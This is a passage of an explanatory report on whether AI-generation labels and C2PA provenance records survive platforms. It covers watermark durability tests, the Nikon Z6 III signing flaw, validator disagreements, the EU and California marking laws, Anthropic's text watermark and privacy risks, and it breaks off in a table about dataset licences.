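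LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin on images with valid Content Credentials, and a user who clicks the pin can see the tool and the owner of the signing certificate. But the image that LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest. If one of Carla's followers downloads her picture and posts it on Pinterest, Pinterest receives it without the manifest.

Manifests are also rare on the open web. IPTC's Metawatch service fetches images from websites and checks their metadata. Its run of 1 July 2026 found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page. The first run, in May, found manifests in four.

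The 15 images came from eight sites. Seven were news or media sites, such as The Kathmandu Post and Kyrgyzstan's Kloop, and the eighth, IPTC's own, supplied four of the images. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other signer. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a delivery network saves the file again.

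This count can't be compared with Indicator's audits because Indicator knew that every item it posted was AI-generated, while Metawatch samples whatever pictures the sites use. Most of those pictures probably never had a manifest. The 0.22% figure doesn't separate them from pictures that lost one, so it can't be used to estimate how many manifests the sites removed.

### Using a watermark to find the manifest again

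The main proposed repair accepts that websites will remove metadata and keeps a second copy of the manifest elsewhere. For Carla's picture it would work as follows:

1. The generator signs the manifest, puts one copy in the file and stores another in an online database.
2. It embeds a watermark with an identifier that points to the stored copy.
3. A social network shrinks the picture and discards the metadata.
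4. A checker detects the watermark, reads the identifier and retrieves the manifest from the database.

The identifier can still point to the picture after it is resized, which an ordinary hash can't do. C2PA calls this a *soft binding*. A fingerprint, which is a hash computed from how the picture looks, can serve the same purpose because it stays the same or nearly the same after small changes. Making one doesn't require altering the picture, but a checker can find a match only if the database already contains the fingerprint.

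OpenAI's public checking tool uses the SynthID watermark only as a sign that the picture came from OpenAI. This is enough for a simple label but doesn't restore the edit history.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), lists 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a picture's manifest, watermark and fingerprint after various errors and attacks. Only 20 give high confidence in the picture's origin, even though the study assumes favourable conditions, in which a secure online service makes and signs the picture and all three methods are in use. These are counts of possible cases, so they don't show what share of real pictures would pass.

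In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The second case is the repair working as intended, but it depends on a demanding condition, that the platform removed the manifest and left everything the hash covers unchanged.

Young and colleagues list twelve combinations in which the manifest is gone but the checker can still read the watermark. Ten of them don't reach high confidence, five because the stored hash doesn't match the file and five because the database has no manifest for the watermark's identifier. Carla's shrunken picture is in the first group. The checker can retrieve OpenAI's manifest, but the hash can't show whether someone only resized the picture or also added a body to the floodwater.

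The Microsoft researchers recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. If platforms followed this advice, most resized pictures in a feed would get no label from their watermark. That seems too strict for a label that says only "made with AI", since an AI picture is still AI-made after resizing. The advice makes more sense for a detailed record of who edited what.

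Their best argument for caution is that a watermark can help discredit a genuine photograph. An attacker uses an AI tool to erase an unimportant detail from a real photo, and the tool truthfully adds a signed manifest and a watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark reports AI involvement, so the attacker can dismiss the whole photo as fake. A checker that also read the manifest could show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so viewers could see how little had changed.

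Fingerprints do worse in the Microsoft study. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. A person therefore has to compare the pictures by eye, and storing thumbnails for this makes the database more expensive. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for investigations but not for automatic, high-confidence checks.

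### How well watermarks survive

The repair also fails if the watermark doesn't last. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, reviewed the evidence on what survives as images and videos circulate. They define a signal's durability as

D = Pr[the signal is detectable after the transformation, given that it was detectable before],

where the transformations are those that pictures actually undergo on a particular route. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal survives 90% of them. The definition matters because a watermark can do well in a laboratory test and still fail on the route from ChatGPT to Instagram.

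Watermarks can usually still be detected after ordinary changes to an image. One watermark, WAM, had a detection probability of 96–98% after common alterations, but only 56–63% after "visual paraphrasing", in which an AI model redraws the picture with much the same content.

The review also includes results from a shared test called W-Bench, which sets each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images. These are the shares of marked images that three of the systems still detected:

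| Watermark | After an AI model regenerated the picture | After an edit to the whole picture | After a local edit | After conversion to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |
| StegaStamp | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% | 30.9% |
| TrustMark | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |

TrustMark altered the original pictures least of the three, and StegaStamp altered them most. Making a watermark harder to remove often makes it easier to see. W-Bench did not include SynthID, so these figures don't show how Carla's watermark would compare.

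False alarms matter when watermarked pictures are rare. Jia and colleagues explain this for software that classifies pictures as synthetic or not, and the same arithmetic applies to watermarks. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures have a watermark and the detector finds 900 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags 99 unmarked pictures, so about one match in ten is wrong. If the rate is 1%, it flags 990 unmarked pictures, and more than half of the matches are wrong.

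Attackers can also forge watermarks. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of watermarks for one family of image generators, in which a single marked picture could be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark. A copied mark is worse than a lost one because it can lead the checker to another picture's manifest and produce a false record.

Tests of the companies' own tools give a rough idea of everyday performance. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

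A watermark checker can give the wrong result even when the watermark is intact. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini could mix up the SynthID results for different items in the same chat. Google fixed the fault in July 2026.

Indicator's next audit, in August 2026, covered detection tools rather than platform labels. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked thirteen companies that make AI content, just after laws in California and the European Union had begun to require such tools. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator.

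### Many watermarks and no common reader

A checker also has to know which watermark to look for. Companies keep their methods secret because anyone who knows how a watermark works can remove it more easily. There can't be an open standard for a watermark that resists attack, so each company's mark needs its own detector. Meta's watermark, Content Seal, isn't compatible with SynthID or C2PA, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*.

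Under the C2PA specification, a checker is supposed to query every watermarking system on an official list, which will get slower and more expensive as the list grows. IPTC's guide describes a shortcut called signposting, in which the generator adds a second, open watermark that only identifies which company's detector to use. C2PA's implementation guidance describes the method, but the specification doesn't yet include it.

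The open watermark in that proposal is TrustMark. Its weakness in W-Bench may not matter much for accidental losses, such as those caused by a platform's resizing. But IPTC warns that TrustMark can't protect against deliberate removal, because its method is public. If an attacker removes the signpost, the checker has to go back to searching the whole list. Young and colleagues also warn that adding too many watermarks to a picture increases detection errors.

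### What a missing mark means

A checker may find nothing in Carla's picture for several reasons. Jia and colleagues want checkers to distinguish a mark that never existed from one that disappeared and one that is present but no longer valid. A checker with only the file often can't tell whether a mark disappeared or never existed.

OpenAI tells users that a picture with no detectable mark could still have come from its tools, while Meta calls it "unlikely" that its AI app or website processed such a picture. However, when Engadget's reporter tried pictures from older Meta models, the detection tool couldn't identify them.

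IPTC hopes that people will eventually see missing C2PA metadata as a sign that a picture might not be trustworthy. That would make stripping the metadata less useful to a forger, but it would also cast doubt on the work of every honest photographer whose camera doesn't support the standard. In Metawatch's July sample, 6,830 of the 6,845 images would have been suspect.

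## When a valid signature misleads

Carla's followers missed the label on her picture because a correct record disappeared on the way to them. A record can also arrive intact and pass the software's checks but still be false. In September 2025, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane as if the camera had taken it.

### Nikon's camera and the pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6 III camera that included the company's first C2PA function, aimed mainly at news organisations and creators who need a high level of trust (Nikon, 2025). Photographers could apply for a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which would then add a signed manifest to their photos. Nikon promised that this would let them prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera and, if they later edited it with C2PA software, that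 nobody had made misleading edits. Nikon noted in a footnote that the camera would add no provenance information to pictures edited on the camera itself.

Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it should not have signed. Nikon told the site that it was investigating and that the function was technically a beta version, although it was open to the public. By 5 September Nikon had suspended the service. Its notice, republished in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), described the fault only as "an issue".

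The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The same weakness affects any certificate that a user revokes. A camera that stays offline continues to display the revoked certificate as valid, according to the *New Setup Menu Item* page of Nikon's camera manual.

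Horshack's first picture came from a camera without a certificate. Over the following weeks, he also got his Z6 III to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug.

PetaPixel reported on Monday 22 September that Nikon had then emailed the service's registered users late the week before, so probably on the 18th or 19th. Nikon wrote that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Pictures signed with those certificates "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, but honest photographers lost their credentials too, because a revocation applies to a whole certificate and the problem was with particular pictures.

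### Why checkers still accepted the pictures

Revoking a certificate doesn't change the pictures already signed with it. The company that issued the certificate (a separate vendor, in Nikon's case) marks it as revoked, and software has to look up that status when it checks a picture. C2PA's software toolkit contained code for the lookup, but the available tools didn't use it by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, his pictures correctly failed the check. On 21 September he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the lookup the default. He told PetaPixel that Nikon itself had done everything it could.

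The rationale for the default was that, with time-stamps, a checker doesn't need to ask an online service about revocation each time somebody opens a picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source C2PA tools, explains that a time-stamp can show that a manifest was signed while the certificate was still valid.

Time-stamping works well if a certificate becomes unsafe at a known moment. If a thief steals a camera's key in June, a picture time-stamped in May is still good. But the fault in the Z6 III existed from the day the service started. A time-stamp on the pug picture would show that the camera signed it before Nikon revoked the certificate, so the checker would accept it.

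### Five security goals

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member at the National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators (programs that check manifests), and version 0.1 of the programme that certifies products as C2PA-conformant. They also used formal methods, analysing a mathematical model of a protocol to find out what an attacker could do.

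They found that C2PA claims only two security goals, and added three that they consider essential for any such system:

| Goal | Whose goal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA's | Validators can detect tampering with the credentials |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA's | Validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers |
| Timestamp agreement | Added | The signing tool and the validator agree on the time-stamp |
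| Validator consistency | Added | Validators that use the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid |
| Strong file integrity | Added | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file |

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. In their analysis, the missing revocation check defeats all five, because an attacker with a compromised key can sign anything. In the ordinary case, where the key is sound, a validator should still detect a change to any pixel that the hash covers. The researchers have no objection to the underlying cryptography and criticize only how the specification combines it.

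Out of concern for privacy, C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked. When a validator does check, the specification allows only OCSP, in which the validator asks an online service about one certificate. The service can then learn that somebody is looking at a picture from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that revocation lists, which C2PA forbids, would be more private. A validator could download the whole list and search it without revealing which certificate it was checking.

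A time-stamp is meant to protect the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without detection. The researchers did this with a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. Since an honest time-stamp service certifies only the current time, the easiest abuse is probably to make an old picture look new, for example by posting a photo of last year's flood as today's. The new stamp would still correctly show that the signature existed on that date. The researchers suggest putting time-stamped statements inside the signed part of the record.

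**Unprotected parts of the file.** A manifest's hash may leave out certain parts of a file, called the exclusion range, so that a photographer can later delete a location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the GPS location in this range. When the researchers changed the location in one of its photos, a conforming validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without flagging the change. Someone could falsify the city in Ana's photo of the flooded street in the same way. It should be possible to allow deletions without also allowing substitutions, and the researchers propose handling deletions with additional signatures instead of exclusion ranges.

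**Expiry.** An image from a C2PA pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep some financial records for 25 months, so a one-year credential expires too soon for either. However, when C2PA froze an early list of trusted signers on 1 January 2026, it promised that anything signed while a certificate on the list was valid would always count as valid under the older rules. Whether a viewer benefits from that promise depends on the validator.

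### Two verdicts on one picture

The researchers also used two conforming validators to check an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe Inspect showed the signature as valid and Verifieddit showed it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation to November 2025, which conflicts with the other evidence. Nikon announced it in September, and by 22 September Horshack's pictures were failing when he forced a revocation check. In their own summary, dated 23 April 2026, the researchers place the Adobe result "over six months" after the revocation, which fits a September revocation but not a November one.

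The two validators had the same file with the same manifest, so no provenance data was lost in transit. The record had been false since the camera signed it. A correction existed outside the file, but Adobe's validator evidently didn't apply it. This reading failure is more dangerous than those on social networks because it gave the user a definite wrong answer. When LinkedIn ignores the field in a Meta AI picture, users just see no label.

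Verifieddit's answer was safer, but it was hard to use without knowing the reason for it. "Invalid" might mean that someone altered the picture, that the certificate expired, or that the validator didn't recognise the signer. A picture editor might reasonably publish a photo with an expired certificate after phoning the photographer. She would be far more careful if she learned that people could make that model of camera sign fakes.

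Two newsrooms could therefore check the same picture, follow their own procedures correctly and make opposite decisions. A forger could try several validators and send the picture with a link to one that accepts it. In a court case, each side could cite a conforming tool that supported its position.

Golaszewski and colleagues give several causes. Manifests lacked information that validators need, such as the version of the specification used to create them. The rules also left too many decisions to each tool. The certification programme relied largely on companies' own reports, set no security requirements for validators and didn't examine source code, so users can learn little from a certificate of conformance about how a validator will treat a revoked key.

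Validators can legitimately disagree if they trust different certificates. For example, a newspaper may configure its validator to trust its own photographers' certificates, which nobody else's software recognises. The researchers' goal therefore requires agreement only between validators with the same specification version and trust lists. Besides the Nikon case, they found validators that disagreed about other images, including on whether a picture was AI-generated, but a handful of examples can't show how common the problem is.

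### Checking the manifest against the watermark

A valid manifest can also contradict the watermark in the same image. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the manifest can present a picture as a person's work while the watermark identifies it as AI-generated, and each can pass its own check.

They know of no working system that compares the two, so they built one. It looks for a valid manifest, reads whether the manifest discloses AI, looks for a watermark, and then combines the answers:

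| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI origin, but no history |
| Yes | No | Only the manifest to go on |
| Yes, discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, doesn't disclose AI | Yes | The two contradict each other |

Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images and prepared each in seven ways, which gave 3,500 files. The first set had no marks, the second had only a watermark, the third had a watermark and an accurate manifest, and the fourth had a watermark and a manifest that left out the AI origin. The last three sets were like the fourth, except that the researchers first compressed the images in one, cropped them in another and simulated a screenshot in the third. The joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly.

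The score was perfect largely because the watermark makes marked and unmarked images easy to tell apart. It consists of 256 bits, and the detector counts it as present if at least 75% of them match. Images without a watermark matched on about 50% of the bits, as expected by chance, while marked images never fell below 90%, even after cropping or the imitation screenshot.

Nemecek and colleagues used only one watermarking method, Pixel Seal, the most robust image watermark in Meta's collection, and they controlled both the marking and the detection. A weaker watermark might not survive ordinary editing, which would leave the joint check with only the misleading manifest. The researchers also signed the manifests with their own certificate. When they submitted an example to the public Content Credentials Verify site, it showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised, which a commercial certificate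 would have avoided. They tested only still images and didn't try the systems that platforms use to moderate posts.

A more serious limit for news organisations is that the test included no genuine signed photographs, which would make up most of what a news agency checks. All 500 images came from an AI model, and none of the seven sets combined a valid manifest with an absent watermark. Each time the detector raised a false alarm on a genuine photograph, the software's result would imply that the photographer had hidden the use of AI.

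The joint check would have caught Horshack's pug only if the image generator had added a watermark and the checker had the right company's detector. Even so, comparing two signals that a platform already reads takes little work, and a contradiction is a good reason to have a person look at the picture. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for a watermark before it issues a manifest, which would prevent many contradictions.

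### C2PA's answer and the newer versions

Validating Content Credentials checks only whether the manifest is well formed, whether anyone has tampered with it, and whether it comes from a trusted signer. C2PA had published its position before either study that this doesn't establish whether the record is true. Its security guidance treats revocation information as optional, and C2PA designed manifests so that software could validate them indefinitely, even after a certificate expires or is revoked.

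This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. A standard can't stop a signer from leaving something out, just as a notary can't stop a client from lying in a document. It is a weaker answer to Golaszewski and colleagues, whose main complaints are about the narrower things C2PA does promise. If a validator accepts a revoked key, a "trusted signer" may be anyone who has obtained that key.

The word "trusted" adds to the confusion. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA isn't meant to determine whether content is trustworthy, yet it includes a trust model. Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what the technology can do in promotional material and public statements. They advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems a little too strict for journalism, since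 an agency that receives signed pictures from its own photographers has other ways to confirm where they came from. A reader with only the file and a validator is in a much weaker position.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, lets software declare which version of the specification it used to create or validate a manifest, and which trust list it used to check the ingredients (C2PA, 2026). This should make it easier to find out why two validators give different results. The new version also clarifies how to handle OCSP responses about revoked certificates, but validators still don't have to query OCSP. It adds terms for more kinds of edit, including proportional resizing, so a platform that signs a shrunken copy can record exactly what it did. Other additions cover live video and plain text files.

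Golaszewski and colleagues want the hash to protect the whole file, but version 2.3 extended the use of exclusion ranges. They still credit that version and Google's Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions. They say version 2.4, which followed in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

### What the signature still proves

The signature on the pug picture proves that someone used the key in Horshack's camera to sign that manifest for exactly those pixels. Ben's signature proved just as much. But it is a mistake to conclude that a camera that signed a picture must also have taken it, even though Nikon promised this at the launch.

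Apple has designed a mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs image data at the sensor, before other software can change it. Apple's servers then develop the picture and sign the result. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers questioned what this proves, since someone can still photograph a screen, and noted that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

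According to *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony's software can verify that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject instead of a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video.

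## Laws that require AI marks to survive

The platforms' voluntary promises mostly determined whether Carla's followers saw an AI label. On 2 August 2026, the European Union and California began to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. EU law binds the company whose system makes the picture and, in some cases, whoever publishes it. California's law will also bind social networks from January 2027 and camera makers from 2028.

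### Article 50 and its code of practice

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name (*providers*) must add a machine-readable mark to the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect the content as AI-generated or manipulated. Organisations and people who use AI systems professionally (*deployers*) must tell their audience about deepfakes, and about AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health.

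Text needs no label if somebody is legally responsible for publishing it and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a spelling check doesn't count as review. Deployers of deepfakes can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because the audience must be able to notice the label without special tools.

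Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The duty now applies to both old and new systems, with exceptions for source code, standard editing and output that only machines process. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

None of this guarantees that Carla's flood picture will carry a label. OpenAI has to mark the picture, but Carla posts it as a private person, and the Commission's guidance exempts personal use even when someone spreads a deepfake on social media. Article 50 doesn't require the network to preserve or show the mark, so the record can be lost in transit without anyone breaching the article.

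The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives the technical detail. The code is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to prove another way that it complies with Article 50.

Signatories generally need to put both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no watermark, because current methods can't mark it reliably.

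The code requires the marks, together, to withstand ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. Signatories must also test the marks against deliberate removal or copying. These requirements apply only "to the extent technically feasible", and the code sets no minimum detection rate. Companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A detector that misses a photograph of a screen, as Google's did in the European Broadcasting Union's test, doesn't automatically put its owner in breach.

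The code also covers some handoffs. If Carla edits her picture with another signatory's AI tool, that signatory must make its best efforts to keep the existing metadata, provided the tool can recognise it through an open standard. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks on purpose, with exceptions for legitimate processing, and may not sell tools for getting around the marks. Signatories that run social networks or search engines, where Carla's label disappeared, are only "encouraged" to preserve the marks.

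Signatories must provide a free detector, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this with a shared detector, a standard way to send queries, or a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still recognises old marks, and a company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities. These rules should help people check pictures years later.

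In its comments on the second draft of the code, WITNESS (2026) warned that motivated disinformation actors would face "zero friction". It proposed that developers build marking into their models, that anyone who adapts a model preserve the marking, and that sites hosting models check for it. The final code only encourages developers to build in a watermark. Under its rule against removing metadata, developers of open-source systems need only use their documentation to alert users to good practice.

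### California's duties for platforms and cameras

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote the duties of AI companies and took effect immediately, on 30 September 2026.

Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain these details or link to a permanent website that does. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. An AI tool that only crops, resizes or adjusts colours doesn't have to add the mark.

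SB 1000 extended California's AI transparency rules to small companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The rules previously applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. The rules don't cover text, which lawmakers had removed from the original law's requirements, according to LexBlog.

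If a licensee disables the marking in a company's system, the company has 72 hours after finding out to end the licence or send a formal notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. But the company doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so it may not find out that one has disabled the marking.

The platform rules in AB 853 start on 1 January 2027. They cover social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A platform must look for provenance data in the content it distributes, tell users when reliable data shows that AI or a camera made the content, and let them inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, it may not "knowingly strip" the data or a digital signature. From the same date, sites that host AI models may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required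 marks, a rule close to what WITNESS wanted in Europe.

| Who handles the item | EU: Article 50 and the code | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI generators and AI editing tools | Must write marks and offer a detector; signatories must try to keep existing metadata | Must write marks in images, audio and video, and offer a checking tool |
| Editing tools without AI | No duty | No duty |
| Large platforms | Signatories encouraged to keep metadata | Must read, keep and show records from 1 January 2027 |
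| Cameras and phones | No duty for ordinary photographs | Must write records by default in devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
| Professional users who publish | Must show a label on deepfakes and some text | No duty |

California's law covers the handoff where Carla's label was most likely to fail. From January, it will be illegal for a network to read a manifest but use it only internally. Neither law covers Ben's ordinary editing program, which can still drop a record before the picture reaches a platform.

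The platform duties apply only to data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body. That should include C2PA manifests and IPTC's field. The duties probably don't cover a secret watermark such as SynthID, so platforms may not have to read the type of mark most likely to survive an upload.

Resizing is another problem because a smaller copy of Carla's picture no longer matches its manifest. The platform could sign a new manifest or link to the old one, since the law allows platforms to use a link to let users inspect the data. But it isn't clear whether a link is enough if the picture no longer contains its manifest, as on LinkedIn. A platform might argue that keeping the manifest wasn't technically feasible, and a court would then have to decide how much effort the law requires.

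The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If courts count only the days, a platform that ignores the rules for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large social network. It could owe far more if courts also count each picture.

Preserving a record also doesn't make it true. A platform that received Horshack's pug picture would have to display the false record that a Nikon camera had taken it, unless it judged that the data didn't "reliably" indicate this.

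### Anthropic's text watermark

Indicator and WITNESS checked companies' detection tools in August and found that compliance was uneven. OpenAI's watermarking mainly covered images and audio at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Google's SynthID also covers text and video, United Nations University reports.

Anthropic, whose Claude models mainly produce text, explained its approach on 14 August in Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method relies on the fact that a language model often has several good choices for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" would do. The process works like this:

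1. The model works out which words could come next and how likely each one is.
2. Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it instead.
3. A checker with the key goes through a finished text and tests how well its words match the choices the key would have produced.

Readers can't see the pattern, and the method doesn't favour any particular word overall. Google DeepMind tested it on some of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

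The checker needs a fairly long text because some words match by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of word choices match the key in ordinary text and 60% in watermarked text. A watermarked passage with 20 free choices would have about 12 matches, but ordinary text would have at least 12 about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 choices, watermarked text would have about 600 matches, and the chance of ordinary text having that many is less than one in a billion.

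Text that offers few word choices carries less of a watermark. Only one word is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect it. Computer code also carries less of a watermark than most prose. If Claude corrects only the grammar in someone's essay, there may be too few new words for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas are the original author's.

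Unlike metadata, the watermark stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it, but a complete rewrite removes it. A match means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, who asked for it, or what sources Claude used.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

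The watermark detector is still in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups can apply to use it, but most people who receive a watermarked text have no way to check it. The EU code allows this restriction for text because a weak match could mislead people. The restriction is a reasonable precaution against false accusations.

Anthropic attaches C2PA manifests to files and offers a public checker. It does not describe a pixel watermark for images made with Claude, although the EU code generally requires two marks for images. A screenshot of a chart made with Claude would therefore lack the only mark Anthropic describes.

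### When a surviving record exposes someone

The main objection to these laws is that a record that survives every handoff can reach people who will use it against its author. WITNESS's early list of possible harms from C2PA included an activist becoming a target after accidentally leaving a location in a picture, and governments using the system to force journalists to identify themselves.

A 2026 WITNESS report uses seven misuse scenarios to examine surveillance risks. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report's warning that provenance systems link identity to content "with cryptographic precision" and can build detailed profiles over time. Checking a picture can also leave a record of who looked at it. WITNESS is calling for safeguards against these risks, not for an end to watermarking.

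Supporters can reply that neither law requires anyone's name in the record. The fields California requires describe the AI system or the camera, and the EU code tells companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it. Anthropic says nobody can trace its watermark to a user or a chat. California also bars AI companies' checking tools from displaying anyone's personal information without their consent, and both sets of rules limit what companies may keep about people who check content.

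This is a good answer for most AI-generated pictures, although a company with detailed logs might still be able to match a picture's identifier to an account. It is weaker for real photographs. Suppose Ana photographs soldiers turning people away from the flooded street and posts the picture anonymously. If her camera signs every photo with the same certificate, anyone who finds that certificate on a picture published under her name can connect the two. Nikon's photographers registered for their certificates, so the company could presumably identify them too.

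C2PA has three main protections against this. Its guidance requires software to get the creator's consent before collecting data, it allows redaction, and it leaves personal identity to a separate, optional specification. To remove a location, Ana's software writes an updated manifest with a new assertion that contains only the camera details. But the World Privacy Forum found that users can't redact the list of actions, such as cropping, and that the new manifest records the redaction. That record can reveal what kind of information is missing. Redaction also doesn't change copies that other people already have.

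A larger problem is that redaction removes assertions but leaves the signature. Leaving the optional identity fields empty doesn't solve this, because Ana can still be identified through her certificate. World Privacy Forum also notes that the software may add sensitive information automatically, a risk C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms.

California's AB 853 could make Ana's position worse. It defines a digital signature as something that identifies "the user or entity" behind a statement, and it forbids platforms from knowingly stripping signatures. Platforms may still remove other data that could identify her. Until now, a social network that discarded all metadata would have protected her by accident. New cameras must also add records by default from 2028, and a photographer who doesn't know about the setting won't turn it off.

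The ban on stripping applies to platforms, so Ana can still remove the whole manifest before she uploads the picture. That is much safer than redacting one field, but it also removes evidence that the photograph is genuine. She could give the signed original to a newspaper she trusts and let it publish a copy without the manifest. If she used an AI tool to blur a face, the EU code makes removing the manifest harder, because a signatory's terms must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks. The code's exceptions include security audits and research but don't mention protecting a source.

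In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, in case a government forces it to. If the agency signs the picture with its own key, the public can't see her certificate, but the agency may still know who sent the picture. Cryptographers have designed signatures that prove membership of a group without revealing the member. Neither law requires cameras or platforms to support such signatures.

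## How sources and licences are lost on the way to a trained model

The EU and California rules on AI marks cover a model's output. People whose work is used to train a model have an older tool, the licence, which sets out what others may do with the work and usually requires them to credit its author. A licence is useful only if its terms reach the people who use copies of the work, and they seldom do when the work is used to train a model.

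### One dataset's route into a paid app

Suppose Dina writes 5,000 questions and answers about flood safety and publishes them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. She chooses the licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt the data if they credit her and don't use it commercially. Four other parties then handle the data:

| Step | What it copies | What it drops or changes |
|---|---|---|
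| A university team merges the data with 200 other datasets | The questions and answers, and Dina's name in a list of references | Her licence file |
| A volunteer uploads the collection to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing datasets and models | The data and a short description | The list of references. The volunteer enters "MIT" as the licence, because the team had used it for its conversion code |
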